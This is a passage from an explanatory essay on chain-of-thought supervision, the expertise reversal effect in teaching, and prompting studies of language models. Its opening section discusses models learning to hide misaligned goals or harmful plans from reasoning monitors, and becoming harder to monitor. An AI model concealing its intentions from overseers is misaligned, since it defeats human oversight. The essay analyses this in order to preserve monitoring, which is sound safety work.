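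The rule also affected how OpenAI released o1-preview. The company hid the chain of thought from users, mainly to protect it from long-term pressure, but also to stop others from training their own models on it. Korbak and colleagues see the same danger in showing users the reasoning, since a company might feel obliged to train away anything embarrassing or legally risky. But users who can read the reasoning can also report problems, and the researchers don't recommend either showing or hiding it.

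OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* gives another reason for the rule. When bad behaviour disappears after training, the model may have stopped misbehaving or learned to hide it. The researchers read the chain of thought to investigate the model's goals, which works only if training has put no pressure on that text. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) applies the same caution to monitoring, discussing how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to obfuscate or evade.

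In practice, the boundary is less strict than Pachocki's wording suggests. In deliberative alignment, OpenAI fine-tunes a model on chains of thought that a judging model has read and approved. This supervises the reasoning in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't break a narrower rule against scoring the chain of thought during reinforcement learning.

OpenAI has also broken the narrower rule by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines the evidence about one such mistake, in which a grader that could see the reasoning scored 1.5% of the attempts used to train a model called GPT-5.4 Thinking. The review describes how so little grading might still matter. If the model mentioned misaligned goals in 0.1% of its attempts and learned to stop mentioning them, its overall monitorability score would hardly change, but an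 overseer would lose the most important warnings. OpenAI's staff told the reviewer that they thought this unlikely but couldn't share their reasons, and public evidence doesn't rule it out.

### Where the two arguments part

When DeepSeek-AI trained R1, it based the helpfulness reward only on the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. It based the safety reward on the whole response, including the chain of thought. Someone who cares only about capability has no objection to this as long as the answers stay good, but for someone who relies on the reasoning being candid, the safety reward is a serious mistake because it teaches the model to leave out the text that would reveal a harmful plan.

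The two sides also disagree about reasoning that nobody can read. If a model gets better answers by mixing languages or using private abbreviations, the capability argument gives no reason to stop it. It even supports using new network designs that reason through internal calculations without writing anything, provided they work. Korbak and colleagues warn that such designs could remove the safety benefit of the chain of thought altogether, and suggest that developers consider this before adopting one.

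The candour argument allows exceptions. Korbak and colleagues think some process supervision might greatly improve a model's behaviour, and that a developer could reasonably accept slightly worse monitorability in return. They treat leaving the reasoning alone as a default that strong evidence could override. Someone persuaded by the capability argument could also make exceptions, but only for supervision that improves the answers.

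The case for free search is strongest with a model that already reasons well, because it finds correct solutions more often and so has more successes to learn from and less need of demonstrations. But such a model can also do more without writing anything down. This weakens the first premise of the candour argument, and an innocent-looking chain of thought therefore provides less reassurance.

### Outcome rewards also shape the reasoning

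The main objection to both arguments is that a developer who rewards only results still shapes the reasoning. Training reinforces whatever text comes before a correct answer, and an outcome reward does not favour text that people can follow. The chain of thought may become terse, drift from ordinary English or switch between languages, as R1-Zero's did. Korbak and colleagues accept that this could get worse as developers use more computing power for outcome-based training.

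DeepSeek-AI wanted its finished product to be readable, though a defender of the capability argument can reply that readability was never the goal. It trained R1 on human-style examples and accepted the slight drop in performance that the language reward caused.

The best reply on candour is that obscure reasoning and misleading reasoning are different problems. An overseer who finds a garbled passage knows that something is wrong and can investigate or refuse to rely on the model, but may have no warning if the model has been trained to produce a clear, innocent account. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) makes a similar distinction between information missing from a chain of thought and information that is present but hard to understand.

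Developers can also measure readability without rewarding it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) provides a prompt that lets any generally capable language model assess a chain of thought for legibility and coverage, two aspects of monitorability. If the scores fall during training, Korbak and colleagues suggest the developer might return to an earlier saved version of the model.

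Choosing a version by its score still selects for that score, but much more weakly than rewarding it would. Picking the best of eight saved versions conveys at most three bits about what the developer wants, whereas a reward could score millions of chains of thought. Going back to an earlier version, however, also discards whatever the model has learned since. A developer who needs both the new skill and readable reasoning would need another solution.

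The reply is less convincing if monitorability declines even when developers leave the reasoning alone, and there are signs that it does. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two warning signs: how well a model performs without a chain of thought, and how well it can follow instructions about the wording or style of its reasoning (its controllability). Models that were better at predicting text before any fine-tuning also reasoned better without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could both increase controllability. The researchers call these measures imperfect but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

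OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has already made this a practical problem. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the model, Astra can do much more without a chain of thought than its predecessor and has more control over what it writes in one. OpenAI says direct pressure on the reasoning did not cause the change. TNW (2026) reports that researchers who signed the 2025 paper with Korbak and colleagues took opposite sides in the public dispute that followed.

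Pachocki agrees that OpenAI can rely on the chain of thought less than before. Besides the two changes seen in Astra, he points out that models increasingly mix reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other models. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so they can no longer cleanly separate out the reasoning and leave it unsupervised. He hopes to supplement chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that read a network's internal activity directly.

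## The case for guidance that is withdrawn as skill grows

Research on teaching supports a third position besides prescribing a model's reasoning or leaving it alone, that the right amount of guidance depends on how much the learner already knows. This argument starts from the learner, while the other two start from what a developer needs, such as reliable answers or candid reasoning. A teacher following this approach shows beginners every step of a solution, then removes steps as they become able to supply them. Psychologists have been testing the idea on schoolchildren, apprentices and university students for about forty years.

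### Worked examples in algebra

Algebra teachers usually demonstrate a method and then set problems for practice. In *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (1985), the psychologists Sweller and Cooper investigated whether students would learn more by studying worked examples instead. They suspected that searching for a solution gets in the way of learning. A beginner solving 3(x − 4) + 5 = 20 may try one operation after another until x stands alone. Even if this works, the beginner has been concentrating on getting closer to the answer and may not have noticed why each operation was the right one.

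According to Matuschak's notes on *The Use of Worked Examples*, the idea came partly from research on chess, which suggested that expertise depends on acquiring schemas. A schema is an organised piece of knowledge that lets someone recognise a type of problem and recall how to solve it. Sweller and Cooper's first experiment looked for schemas in algebra by comparing mathematics students in Year 9, Year 11 and university. The more experienced students remembered equations better. They were also better at telling apart equations that look alike but need different methods. (The equations 2x + 6 = 10 and 2x + 6 = 10x are a simple case, since only the second requires collecting the x terms on one side.)

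The other four experiments compared worked examples with conventional problems. Studying an example took considerably less time than solving a problem, and students who had studied examples later solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. Matuschak notes that in the fifth experiment, which controlled for study time, these students took about half as long on the test problems and made a fifth as many errors.

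However, the benefit appeared only on problems with the same structure as the examples, and even modest variations removed it. Sweller and Cooper concluded that a novice's knowledge of algebra consists of a limited number of schemas, and that general rules may emerge only after a lot of practice on a wider range of problems.

### The average benefit in mathematics

Researchers have since run a great many studies of worked examples. Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, combined the better ones. They screened 8,033 abstracts and kept 55 studies, which covered students from elementary school to university and provided 181 separate estimates of the effect. The average was g = 0.48, where

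g = (average score with worked examples − average score in the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

with a small correction for studies that have few participants. The standard deviation measures how widely students' scores spread around the average. If it is 15 points on some test, an effect of 0.48 is worth about 7 points. Assuming that scores follow a bell curve, the average student taught with worked examples would do better than about 68% of the comparison group. This is a useful gain, but the two groups still overlap a lot.

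Barbieri and colleagues also checked whether the benefit depended on how teachers used the examples:

- **Correct and incorrect examples.** Some teachers show students a faulty solution, alone or beside a correct one, so that they can learn from the mistake. Studies that used only correct examples found larger benefits.
- **Self-explanation prompts.** These ask students to explain the steps of an example to themselves. Studies that included them found smaller benefits than studies that used examples without them.
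- **Timing.** The benefit was of medium size whether students used the examples to acquire a skill or to practise it.

The result for self-explanation prompts is surprising, because explaining a step would seem to require understanding it. One possible reason is that the prompts give beginners an extra task on top of following the solution. But this comparison is across studies that may have differed in other ways, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment that randomly assigned students to receive prompts or not.

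Students who are practising a skill may still know little about it, so the finding that examples were still useful during practice is not necessarily evidence against withdrawing them later. To find out whether examples lose their value, researchers have to compare learners with different amounts of knowledge.

### When the benefit reverses

In *When Problem Solving Is Superior to Studying Worked Examples* (2001), Kalyuga et al. taught inexperienced mechanical apprentices to program relay circuits, which use electrically operated switches. Some apprentices studied a series of worked examples, while others solved problems. At first, those who studied examples did better on tests and reported less mental effort. As the apprentices learned more about the subject, the examples became redundant, and solving problems became the better way to learn.

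The advantage changed as the same trainees became more knowledgeable over the extended training. This is more informative than a single comparison of weak and strong students, who may also differ in confidence, general ability or interest, any of which could affect how they respond to examples.

The pattern takes its name from *The expertise reversal effect* (2003), a review by Kalyuga, Ayres, Chandler and Sweller. The name covers both guidance that stops helping experienced learners and guidance that harms them. Leaving guidance in place wastes some time if it has merely stopped helping, but harmful guidance gives the teacher a reason to remove it even when providing it takes no time or effort.

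The largest test of the stronger claim is *A cornerstone of adaptivity* (Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, 2025), a meta-analysis of 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants and 176 estimates. *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, a Learning and the Brain article for teachers, reports the main results. Learners with little prior knowledge learned more with high support (d = 0.505), while learners with a lot of prior knowledge learned more with low support (d = −0.428 for high support). Like g, d is a difference between averages divided by a standard deviation, so both can go in the same table. The last two columns are illustrative conversions that assume a test with a standard deviation of 15 points and scores that follow a bell curve.

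| Who was learning | What researchers compared | Effect size | Difference in points | Share of the comparison group that the average guided learner outscores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics students of all levels | Worked examples with other teaching | 0.48 | +7.2 | 68% |
| Learners with little prior knowledge | High support with low support | 0.505 | +7.6 | 69% |
| Learners with a lot of prior knowledge | High support with low support | −0.428 | −6.4 | 33% |

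The negative figure in the last row means that, on average, knowledgeable learners did worse with more support than they would have done with less. Their loss was nearly as large as the gain for beginners. A teacher who gives everybody the same amount of support therefore helps some students at the expense of others.

The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. Few of the studies took place in primary schools. Learning and the Brain also warns that there is no exact line between low and high prior knowledge, or between low and high support. The two averages therefore don't show how much a learner has to know before support starts to do harm, and they offer little help with students who have intermediate knowledge.

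### Three explanations for the harm

The usual explanation comes from cognitive load theory, which Sweller developed in the 1980s. Working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment, can process only a few items at once, and only briefly. Long-term memory has no such narrow limit, and a schema (an organized piece of knowledge) stored there counts as a single item when a person recalls it. Someone who already knows that 25 × 4 is 100 can easily work out 25 × 25 × 4, because they can recall part of the calculation.

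The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, an edited version of a chapter by Lee and Kalyuga, divides the load on working memory into two kinds, which take up the same limited space. Intrinsic load comes from the thinking that a task requires, such as connecting one step to the next. Extraneous load comes from mental work that doesn't contribute to learning, such as reading a written explanation while listening to the same words.

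The theory predicts a reversal because the same material can impose different loads on different people. A worked solution to 3(x − 4) + 5 = 20 might begin by subtracting 5 from both sides, which gives 3(x − 4) = 15. A beginner no longer has to search for a first step and can concentrate on why this one works. A more skilled student may prefer to expand the bracket, which gives 3x − 7 = 20, then 3x = 27 and x = 9. Both routes are correct, but the guidance gives the skilled student the extra work of breaking off from a familiar method to check that the two agree.

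Lee and Kalyuga describe an experiment in which this seems to have happened. Oksa, Kalyuga and Chandler (2010) gave people extracts from Shakespeare's plays, either alone or with a modern English translation and explanatory notes beside each line. The notes helped novices learn more, but highly skilled readers of Shakespeare learned more without them. Skilled readers who had the notes reported a higher mental load. They couldn't help checking the explanations against their own interpretations, which distracted them from the original text.

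One weakness in the evidence for this account is that researchers often measure load by asking people how hard a task felt. Likourezos and Kalyuga (2019), in *The variability effect in high and low guidance instruction*, found that a task can feel much easier without producing more learning. They taught quadratic functions to 68 adults preparing for university, then gave half of them worked examples and half of them problems to solve. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated the difficulty of studying examples at about 2.7 and of solving problems at about 6.4. On the test afterwards, the groups scored about 40% and 39%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

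Likourezos and Kalyuga suggest that the sample may have been too small to detect a benefit, or that the students may have known too much already, since they averaged 70% on earlier class tests. The second suggestion is hard to reconcile with the design, which treated every student as a novice because none had yet studied the topic on the course. The teaching may also have reduced the contrast between the groups, because an instructor demonstrated solutions on the board to all the students before some went on to solve problems themselves. Reading a solution is less demanding than producing one, so the lower ratings may reflect an easier activity rather than a better use of working memory.

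A rival explanation comes from self-determination theory, which holds that people are more motivated when they feel competent, connected to others and free to direct their own work. Learning and the Brain applies this to a history class, where close support can make a beginner feel more competent and closer to the teacher, but a student who already knows the material may feel bored and constrained.

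A study of learning journals by Nückles and colleagues (2010) fits this explanation well. University students on a psychology course wrote journals about what they were learning, and some received prompts suggesting how to organise and reflect on the material. The prompts helped at first. By the second half of the semester, they made no difference to how much students learned, and students who still received them were less motivated and put in less effort. Lee and Kalyuga interpret this as guidance interfering with strategies the students had already internalised.

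The two explanations predict different effects on effort. If redundant guidance overloads working memory, skilled learners who receive it should find the work harder, as the Shakespeare readers did. If guidance reduces motivation, they should try less, as the journal writers did. Both may be true in different settings, though the practical advice differs slightly. Letting students ignore the guidance might solve a motivational problem, but the Shakespeare readers could not ignore notes that were in front of them.

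A third possibility is that worked examples do skilled learners no harm beyond taking up time they could have spent practising. An experiment can test this by giving every group the same number of steps to solve and changing only when the solutions appear. It would not show whether any of these causes applies to a language model.

### Removing the steps one at a time

Fading withdraws guidance step by step as a learner's skill grows. The most common version, backward fading, starts with a complete worked example. The next problem omits the last step of the solution, the one after that omits the last two, and so on until the student is solving whole problems. Here is a sequence for equations of the form used above:

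| Problem | Steps the teacher shows | Steps the student supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 3(x − 4) + 5 = 20 | 3(x − 4) = 15, then x − 4 = 5, then x = 9 | None |
| 4(x − 1) + 2 = 22 | 4(x − 1) = 20, then x − 1 = 5 | x = 6 |
| 2(x − 7) + 9 = 15 | 2(x − 7) = 6 | x − 7 = 3, then x = 10 |
| 5(x − 3) + 4 = 34 | None | 5(x − 3) = 30, then x − 3 = 6, then x = 9 |

In the second problem, the earlier steps are still shown, and the student only has to add 1 to both sides. By the fourth, the student has to decide what to do first, which is often the hardest part for a beginner. The problems share the same structure but use different numbers so that the student can't copy an earlier answer.

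Reisslein, Atkinson and colleagues (2006), in *Encountering the expertise reversal effect with a computer-based environment*, explain this order with a four-stage account of how people acquire a skill. In the first stage, learners solve a problem by comparing it with a specific example. In the second, they begin to form general rules that they can put into words. In the third, sustained practice turns those rules into procedures that need less attention. By the fourth, learners have seen so many problems that they can often recall a solution directly. Examples matter most in the first stage and early in the second, and practice matters most in the third. Fading is meant to move students gradually from examples to practice.

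Reisslein and colleagues tested fading on 185 students in introductory engineering courses. A computer program taught the students to calculate the total resistance of an electrical circuit, using four problems for each of two kinds of circuit. The researchers divided the students into low and high prior knowledge on the basis of a test taken a week earlier, then assigned them at random to one of three arrangements:

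- **Example first.** Students studied a worked example, then solved a similar problem, and repeated the pair.
- **Problem first.** Students tried a problem, then saw a worked example of the same type, and repeated the pair.
- **Backward fading.** Students went through a sequence like the one in the table.

All three arrangements gave students the same amount of practice and differed only in its order. Every problem had three steps, and for each kind of circuit students saw six steps worked out and solved six themselves. In the faded sequence, they solved no steps in the first problem, then one, two and three in the problems that followed. In the paired arrangements, they solved all three steps of two problems and none of the other two.

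Averaged over all the students, the three arrangements worked equally well, although the researchers had expected fading to beat the example-first arrangement. But students with low prior knowledge benefited most when the example came first, while those with high prior knowledge benefited most when the problem came first. Less practice can't explain this result, because the students who saw examples first had just as many steps to solve.

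The results support adjusting guidance to students' knowledge, but not this fading schedule, which wasn't the best arrangement for either group. Under a fixed schedule, even a skilled student has to begin with a complete example, and a beginner has to start contributing after seeing only one. Reisslein and colleagues cite earlier studies of probability and statistics in which backward fading helped, so the result may also depend on the subject or the students.

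Nückles and colleagues withdrew the journal prompts gradually, taking account of how each student had performed at the previous stage. Lee and Kalyuga report that these students did better than students who kept the prompts permanently. This is evidence for withdrawing the prompts at some point, but it doesn't establish that the individual adjustments mattered, since a fixed schedule might have improved on permanent prompts just as much.

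### The assistance dilemma

Even a teacher who believes guidance should shrink as students improve has to decide how much to give at any moment. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven call this the assistance dilemma, the question of how a teacher or teaching program should balance giving and withholding help so that students learn the most. They raised it in connection with Cognitive Tutors, programs that give students problems, respond to their work as they go, and choose the next problem based on how they did.

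Suppose a student working on 4(x − 1) + 2 = 22 has reached 4(x − 1) = 20 and stops. The program could wait, ask what is being done to the bracket, or show the next line, x − 1 = 5. Waiting gives the student a chance to find the step and remember it, but may lead to several minutes of guessing. Showing the line saves time and prevents a mistake, but leaves the student with less to work out. Asking about the bracket is a compromise that will be too much help for some students and too little for others.

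The expertise reversal effect suggests that students should get less help as they learn more, but not how much less or when. Timing is difficult because help hides what a student can do alone. A student who gets the right answer after seeing two of the three steps may not be able to supply those two unaided. The program can test this only by withholding them, and if it does so too soon, the student loses time. Koedinger and Aleven considered the right balance between giving and withholding help a fundamental open problem, and called for research that would yield more specific rules.

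The dilemma also raised a doubt about the original research on worked examples. Many experiments compared examples with unaided problem solving, so the examples may have looked good only because the alternative was so poor. Students who get feedback on every step might not need them. Schwonke, Renkl and colleagues (2009), in *The worked-example effect*, tested this by adding faded worked examples to a Cognitive Tutor and comparing it with the standard version. In their first experiment, students with the examples acquired about the same skill and understanding in less time. In a second experiment, the examples again saved time.

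For students who already have a good tutor, then, the advantage of worked examples may be that they learn faster. That is a smaller benefit than the higher test scores that Barbieri and colleagues found on average, and it suggests that the size of the effect depends on what help the comparison group receives.

### Learning, performance and expertise

Most of this research measures what people have learned after the guidance is removed. Reisslein and colleagues varied how students worked through the computer lessons, then gave everyone the same test on paper, with no solutions to consult. The negative effect in the 2025 meta-analysis is also about how much knowledgeable people learned. It doesn't establish that they would solve a problem less accurately with a worked example in front of them. A worked example could make a student's answer to the current problem more reliable and still leave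 the student less practiced at solving later ones.

Some research finds reversals in performance itself, and Kalyuga, Rikers and Paas (2012) review examples from several fields in *Educational Implications of Expertise Reversal Effects in Learning and Performance*. In sport, novices performed well when they had to concentrate on technique or accuracy, but experts did worse under those conditions than when they had to be fast. In medicine, less experienced students can sometimes recall details of specific cases better than experienced doctors.

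The sports result is more relevant than the medical one because an instruction to attend to technique tells experts how to do something they can already do. But it concerns physical movement, and an instruction that disrupts a golfer's swing may not disrupt someone doing algebra. The medical result shows that experience can make people worse at one kind of task, but it involves no guidance, so it doesn't show that instructions make experienced people worse.

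Lee and Kalyuga explain that "expert" in this research refers to narrow knowledge of a particular task, usually relative to other learners. In the circuits study, the test that separated low from high prior knowledge had six multiple-choice questions, such as what an electrical current is, and six single-step problems. A student could do well on it and still know far less than an electrical engineer. The Shakespeare study came closer to testing people with real expertise. A reversal changes only the ranking of the teaching methods, and experts usually still do better than novices under all of them.

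These experiments also differ from form supervision because a worked example supplies the content of a solution as well as its form. When a skilled student does better without one, the absence of either could be the reason. The journal prompts are closer to pure form supervision, since they guided how students wrote without supplying the material. In the later part of the course, they reduced motivation and effort but not learning.

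In the circuits study, the solutions had the same three labelled steps for every student, whether the example or the problem came first. The students had also learned to find the total resistance from basic principles, which takes longer than the usual formula for anyone who knows it. With resistances of 20 and 40 ohms in series and a current of 0.1 amps, they would work out voltages of 2 and 4 volts, add them to get 6, and divide by 0.1 to get 60 ohms. The formula only requires adding 20 and 40. The knowledgeable students did best when they tried to fill in the steps before seeing them, but Reisslein and colleagues did not test whether letting them choose their own method would have worked even better.

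## Do prescribed steps and examples in the prompt hurt strong models?

The easiest way to test for an expertise reversal in language models is to vary the prompt, because a researcher can give the same model the same problems with and without guidance. If there is a reversal, a prompt that raises a weaker model's accuracy should lower a stronger model's. These experiments measure performance while the guidance is present, whereas most research on teaching measures it afterward, so similar results would be only suggestive.

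### One set of rules, three models

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, reports a reversal on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Khan compared three prompts. The first contained only the problem, and the second added an instruction to think step by step and give the reasoning before the answer. The third and most elaborate described the model as "a pure mathematical reasoning engine" and included four rules: use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, use no outside common sense, show all the arithmetic step by step, and write the answer after the words "Final Answer:".

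| Model | Number of problems | Problem alone | "Think step by step" | Four rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.00% | 96.36% | 94.00% |

The rules seem to have stopped GPT-4o from adding assumptions. In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests won't turn up. She has invited 16 people and bags cost $2 each, so the correct answer is $24. When Khan asked for step-by-step thinking, GPT-4o allowed for the absences twice and answered $18. With the rules, it took "per invited guest" literally and got $24.

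Reading problems too literally hurt GPT-5. In another problem, Suzy's iPhone is one year old, Ben's is "two times older", and Brandon's is four times older than Ben's. The expected answer for Brandon's phone is 8 years, since most people take "two times older" to mean twice as old. With the rules, GPT-5 added the multiple to the original age, making Ben's phone 3 years old and the final answer wrong. (Khan gives that answer as 12, but the quoted working reaches 15 before it breaks off.) GPT-5 also declined to calculate a lemonade stand's takings because "the same price" might mean the same total.

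The evidence that the rules helped GPT-4o is weak, because it rests on a difference of four problems in 100. If the rules corrected four answers and spoiled none, two equally good prompts would produce a split at least that uneven 12.5% of the time by chance. Khan's breakdown of the errors suggests that the rules may instead have corrected six answers and spoiled two, in which case the figure is 29%. One error that Khan counts against the simpler prompt is also doubtful. The problem gives the sequence 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 and asks for the next term. The differences are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so GPT-4o's answer of 17 is reasonable. Khan's answer of 18 comes from a rule stated in the problem that doesn't fit the earlier terms.

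The GPT-5 result is firmer, with 79 errors under the rules and 48 under the simpler instruction. That gap is about 2.8 standard errors if we treat the two sets of answers as independent samples, and at least 2.75 no matter how many errors the two sets share. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a hundred comparisons.

However, GPT-5 solved 1,238 problems with the rules and the same number with no instructions. It did better only with "think step by step". The rules also asked for step-by-step work, so something else in that prompt probably cancelled the benefit. The errors Khan describes mostly point to the ban on outside knowledge, which limits what the model may take into account. They provide little evidence about whether numbered steps or a fixed order of reasoning hurt the model.

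The grading favoured the prompt with the rules. Khan's scoring program looked first for the words "Final Answer:", which only that prompt asked for, then for a boxed answer, and otherwise took the last number in the response. The last number can be the wrong one. For example, the program would read "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)" as 40. This may have contributed to the rules' lead on GPT-4o, but it can't explain why they did worse on GPT-5.

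Khan ran each problem only once, and when accuracy is this close to 100%, a few ambiguous problems can decide which prompt scores higher. It is also unclear which model Khan tested as GPT-5, because the version label, "gpt-5-preview-2024-10-01", has a date ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5.

### Worked examples for models that can already solve the problem

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether worked examples still help newer models with mathematics. It used GSM8K and MATH, a harder collection of 5,000 competition problems, to test models from several families, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series (0.5 to 72 billion parameters). Every prompt asked the model to reason step by step and put its answer in a box, so the prompts differed only in whether they included examples.

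Cheng and colleagues first had to correct the grading of GSM8K. Widely used testing programs took the last number in a response as the answer and often missed the boxed answers that models gave when the prompt had no examples. This made examples appear to help. When they graded the boxed number instead, the advantage disappeared, because the models had mainly learned from the examples how to present an answer.

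With the corrected grading, eight examples usually left the stronger models' accuracy the same or slightly lower, regardless of how the researchers chose them. The Qwen2.5 models' few gains on GSM8K were around 0.2 percentage points. Older models such as LLaMA2-7B improved markedly with examples, as did LLaMA3.2-1B, a recent model with only one billion parameters. But Qwen2.5-1.5B, only slightly larger, did best without examples, so models didn't have to be very strong to stop benefiting.

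This reversal is milder because the examples did little harm. Cheng and colleagues think strong models largely ignore the examples. When they replaced half the text of the examples with "XXX", the 72-billion-parameter model often did as well as before or slightly better.

The paper's error counts suggest that examples can change which problems a model gets wrong even when its overall accuracy stays about the same. On GSM8K, LLaMA3.1-8B made 183 errors without examples and 182 with eight examples, but it missed only 91 problems both times. Adding the examples therefore corrected 92 answers and introduced 91 new errors.

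Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found greater harm when they tested five reasoning models in *From Harm to Help*. For each test question, they gave the models the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000 solved ones, with long chains of thought written by DeepSeek-R1. These examples should have suited the models well. Two of the five had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so even the style was familiar to them.

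Even one example lowered accuracy on the 2025 AIME by roughly 6% to 16%, and three examples lowered it by up to 35%. On graduate-level science questions, three examples lowered accuracy by 4% to 8%. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-R1, but it also got worse as the number of examples grew.

DeepSeek-AI also found that few-shot prompts consistently made R1 perform worse. It advises users to describe the problem directly and specify the output format they want. According to Wang and colleagues, OpenAI recommends against chain-of-thought prompts for its o-series reasoning models.

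The examples did contain useful information. Wang and colleagues developed a procedure in which the model compares the example with the new problem, notes which strategies carry over, and then solves the new problem without seeing the example. GPT-4.1's score on the AIME rose from 34% to 48%, and o1-mini's rose by 2.7 points. The procedure also has the model write more before it answers, which may account for part of the gain. Even so, the results suggest that a strong model can learn from a worked example if it doesn't see the full solution while solving the new problem.

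### Models that reason without an instruction

Asking a model to think step by step can become less useful even while step-by-step reasoning remains valuable. Researchers usually measure the benefit of the instruction by comparing it with a prompt that asks for the answer alone. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) tested 29 models with up to 35 billion parameters and found that many reason in writing anyway. Even when told not to show working "under any circumstances", the models gave long answers a third of the time.

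Ariel and colleagues therefore added a stricter comparison. They wrote the opening of the model's answer and cut the model off a few words later, which left no room for reasoning. They also tested Qwen4-Max, a leading commercial model, with its built-in reasoning mode switched off. On MATH-500, step-by-step prompting raised its accuracy by 2.7 points compared with asking for the answer alone, but by 16.0 points compared with forcing a short answer. When asked for the answer alone, Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79% of the questions.

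The choice of baseline can even reverse the trend across models. On GSM8K, when the researchers merely asked for short answers in the baseline, the gain from step-by-step prompting was 0.32 points smaller for each extra point of initial accuracy, but when they forced short answers, it was 0.34 points larger. A finding that strong models gain little from "think step by step" may therefore mean only that they were already reasoning step by step without the prompt.

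The same study includes a clear case of examples doing harm because of their form. Ariel and colleagues showed the models five GSM8K problems with answers but no reasoning, then asked for the answer to a new one. The share of long responses fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, and average accuracy fell by 5.67 points. When they forced short answers, leaving almost no reasoning for the examples to suppress, the same examples raised accuracy by 2.87 points. The content of the examples seems to have helped slightly, but their brevity led the models to stop reasoning.

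### Written procedures for agents

People often give agents much longer guidance than a few rules or examples. One common type is a "Skill", a folder of written instructions for a kind of task, sometimes with scripts and reference material, which the agent can open as it works. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested human-written Skills on 87 tasks in eight fields, from flood analysis to spreadsheet work. It used 18 set-ups, each combining a model with software that lets it use files and tools. Each set-up attempted every task three times with Skills and three times without, and a program checked the results.

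Strong models don't always do better without written procedures. Adding such procedures, called Skills, raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 set-ups improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. The strongest, GPT-5.5 running in a program called OpenHands, went from 51.5% to 67.3%.

The average gain is an optimistic estimate, however. Li and colleagues required each task to be much easier with Skills than without, and rejected tasks on which Skills made no measurable difference. They also chose better Skills than most that are publicly available. Ordinary tasks would probably benefit less.

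Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, found much less benefit from another kind of guidance, the instruction files that many software projects include for coding agents. These files, often called AGENTS.md, explain how the project is organised, which tools to use and how to test changes. The researchers collected 138 programming tasks from 12 projects whose developers had provided such a file, and ran four agents on the tasks with and without the file.

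| Model behind the agent | Success without the file | Success with the developers' file | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 70.3% | −2.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | +2.9 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 55.8% | +1.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 53.6% | +7.9 |

The average improvement of 2.4 points could easily be due to chance. When the agents' own models wrote the files, the success rate fell by 2 points on these tasks and by half a point on 300 tasks from better-known projects, but those differences could also be due to chance. The effect on cost was clearer, with model-written files making the agents 20% more expensive to run on one set of tasks and 23% on the other.

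The instructions changed how the agents worked without making them noticeably more successful. When the file mentioned a tool called uv, the agents used it an average of 1.6 times per task, and they almost never used it otherwise. With the files, they also ran more tests and read more of the code, and GPT-5.2 wrote about 20% more reasoning when it had the developers' file. The extra work may depend on the set-up, since *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) mentions another study of AGENTS.md files that found savings in time and text.

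### Whether the benefit shrinks as models improve

The AGENTS.md results fit the pattern expected from an expertise reversal. The most successful agent did slightly worse with the developers' file, and the least successful agent gained the most. But each success rate has a standard error of about 4 points, and every agent attempted each task only once. The pattern justifies a larger experiment but is too uncertain to support a conclusion by itself.

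SkillsBench covers more models and shows no clear trend. Across its 18 set-ups, the correlation between the pass rate without Skills and the gain from them is about −0.03. The weakest model strongly affects this figure because it gained only 4.1 points, perhaps because it couldn't make good use of the instructions. Without that model, the correlation is about −0.33, so stronger set-ups tended to gain less, but chance could easily produce a correlation of that size among 17 set-ups.

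Even the −0.33 is probably exaggerated. If a set-up scores low by chance without Skills, its apparent gain rises, so random error alone creates a negative correlation. Ariel and colleagues avoided this problem by using different prompts to measure each model's starting accuracy and its gain.

Other differences between the set-ups mattered at least as much as model strength. Gemini 3.5 Flash started at 41.1% and gained 7.1 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, running in different software, started at 36.0% and gained 24.8. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in one program and 11.1 in another.

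Smaller studies of prompting disagree about who benefits:

- **Planning.** In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), prompts that prescribed ways of reasoning helped GPT-5-Thinking but made GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro worse. GPT-5-mini more often gave no solution or asked for clarification.
- **Writing.** *Beyond Poetry* (2026) tested five models on *maqamat*, a classical Arabic literary form. Rules or examples gave the two strongest models their best scores for rhetoric and coherence, but unsettled the weaker ones.
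- **Simulated teaching.** *Geist in the Machine* (2026) reports that detailed rules improved weak models and made strong ones worse, as Khan found. The researchers changed several prompts at once, so it is hard to tell which change was responsible.

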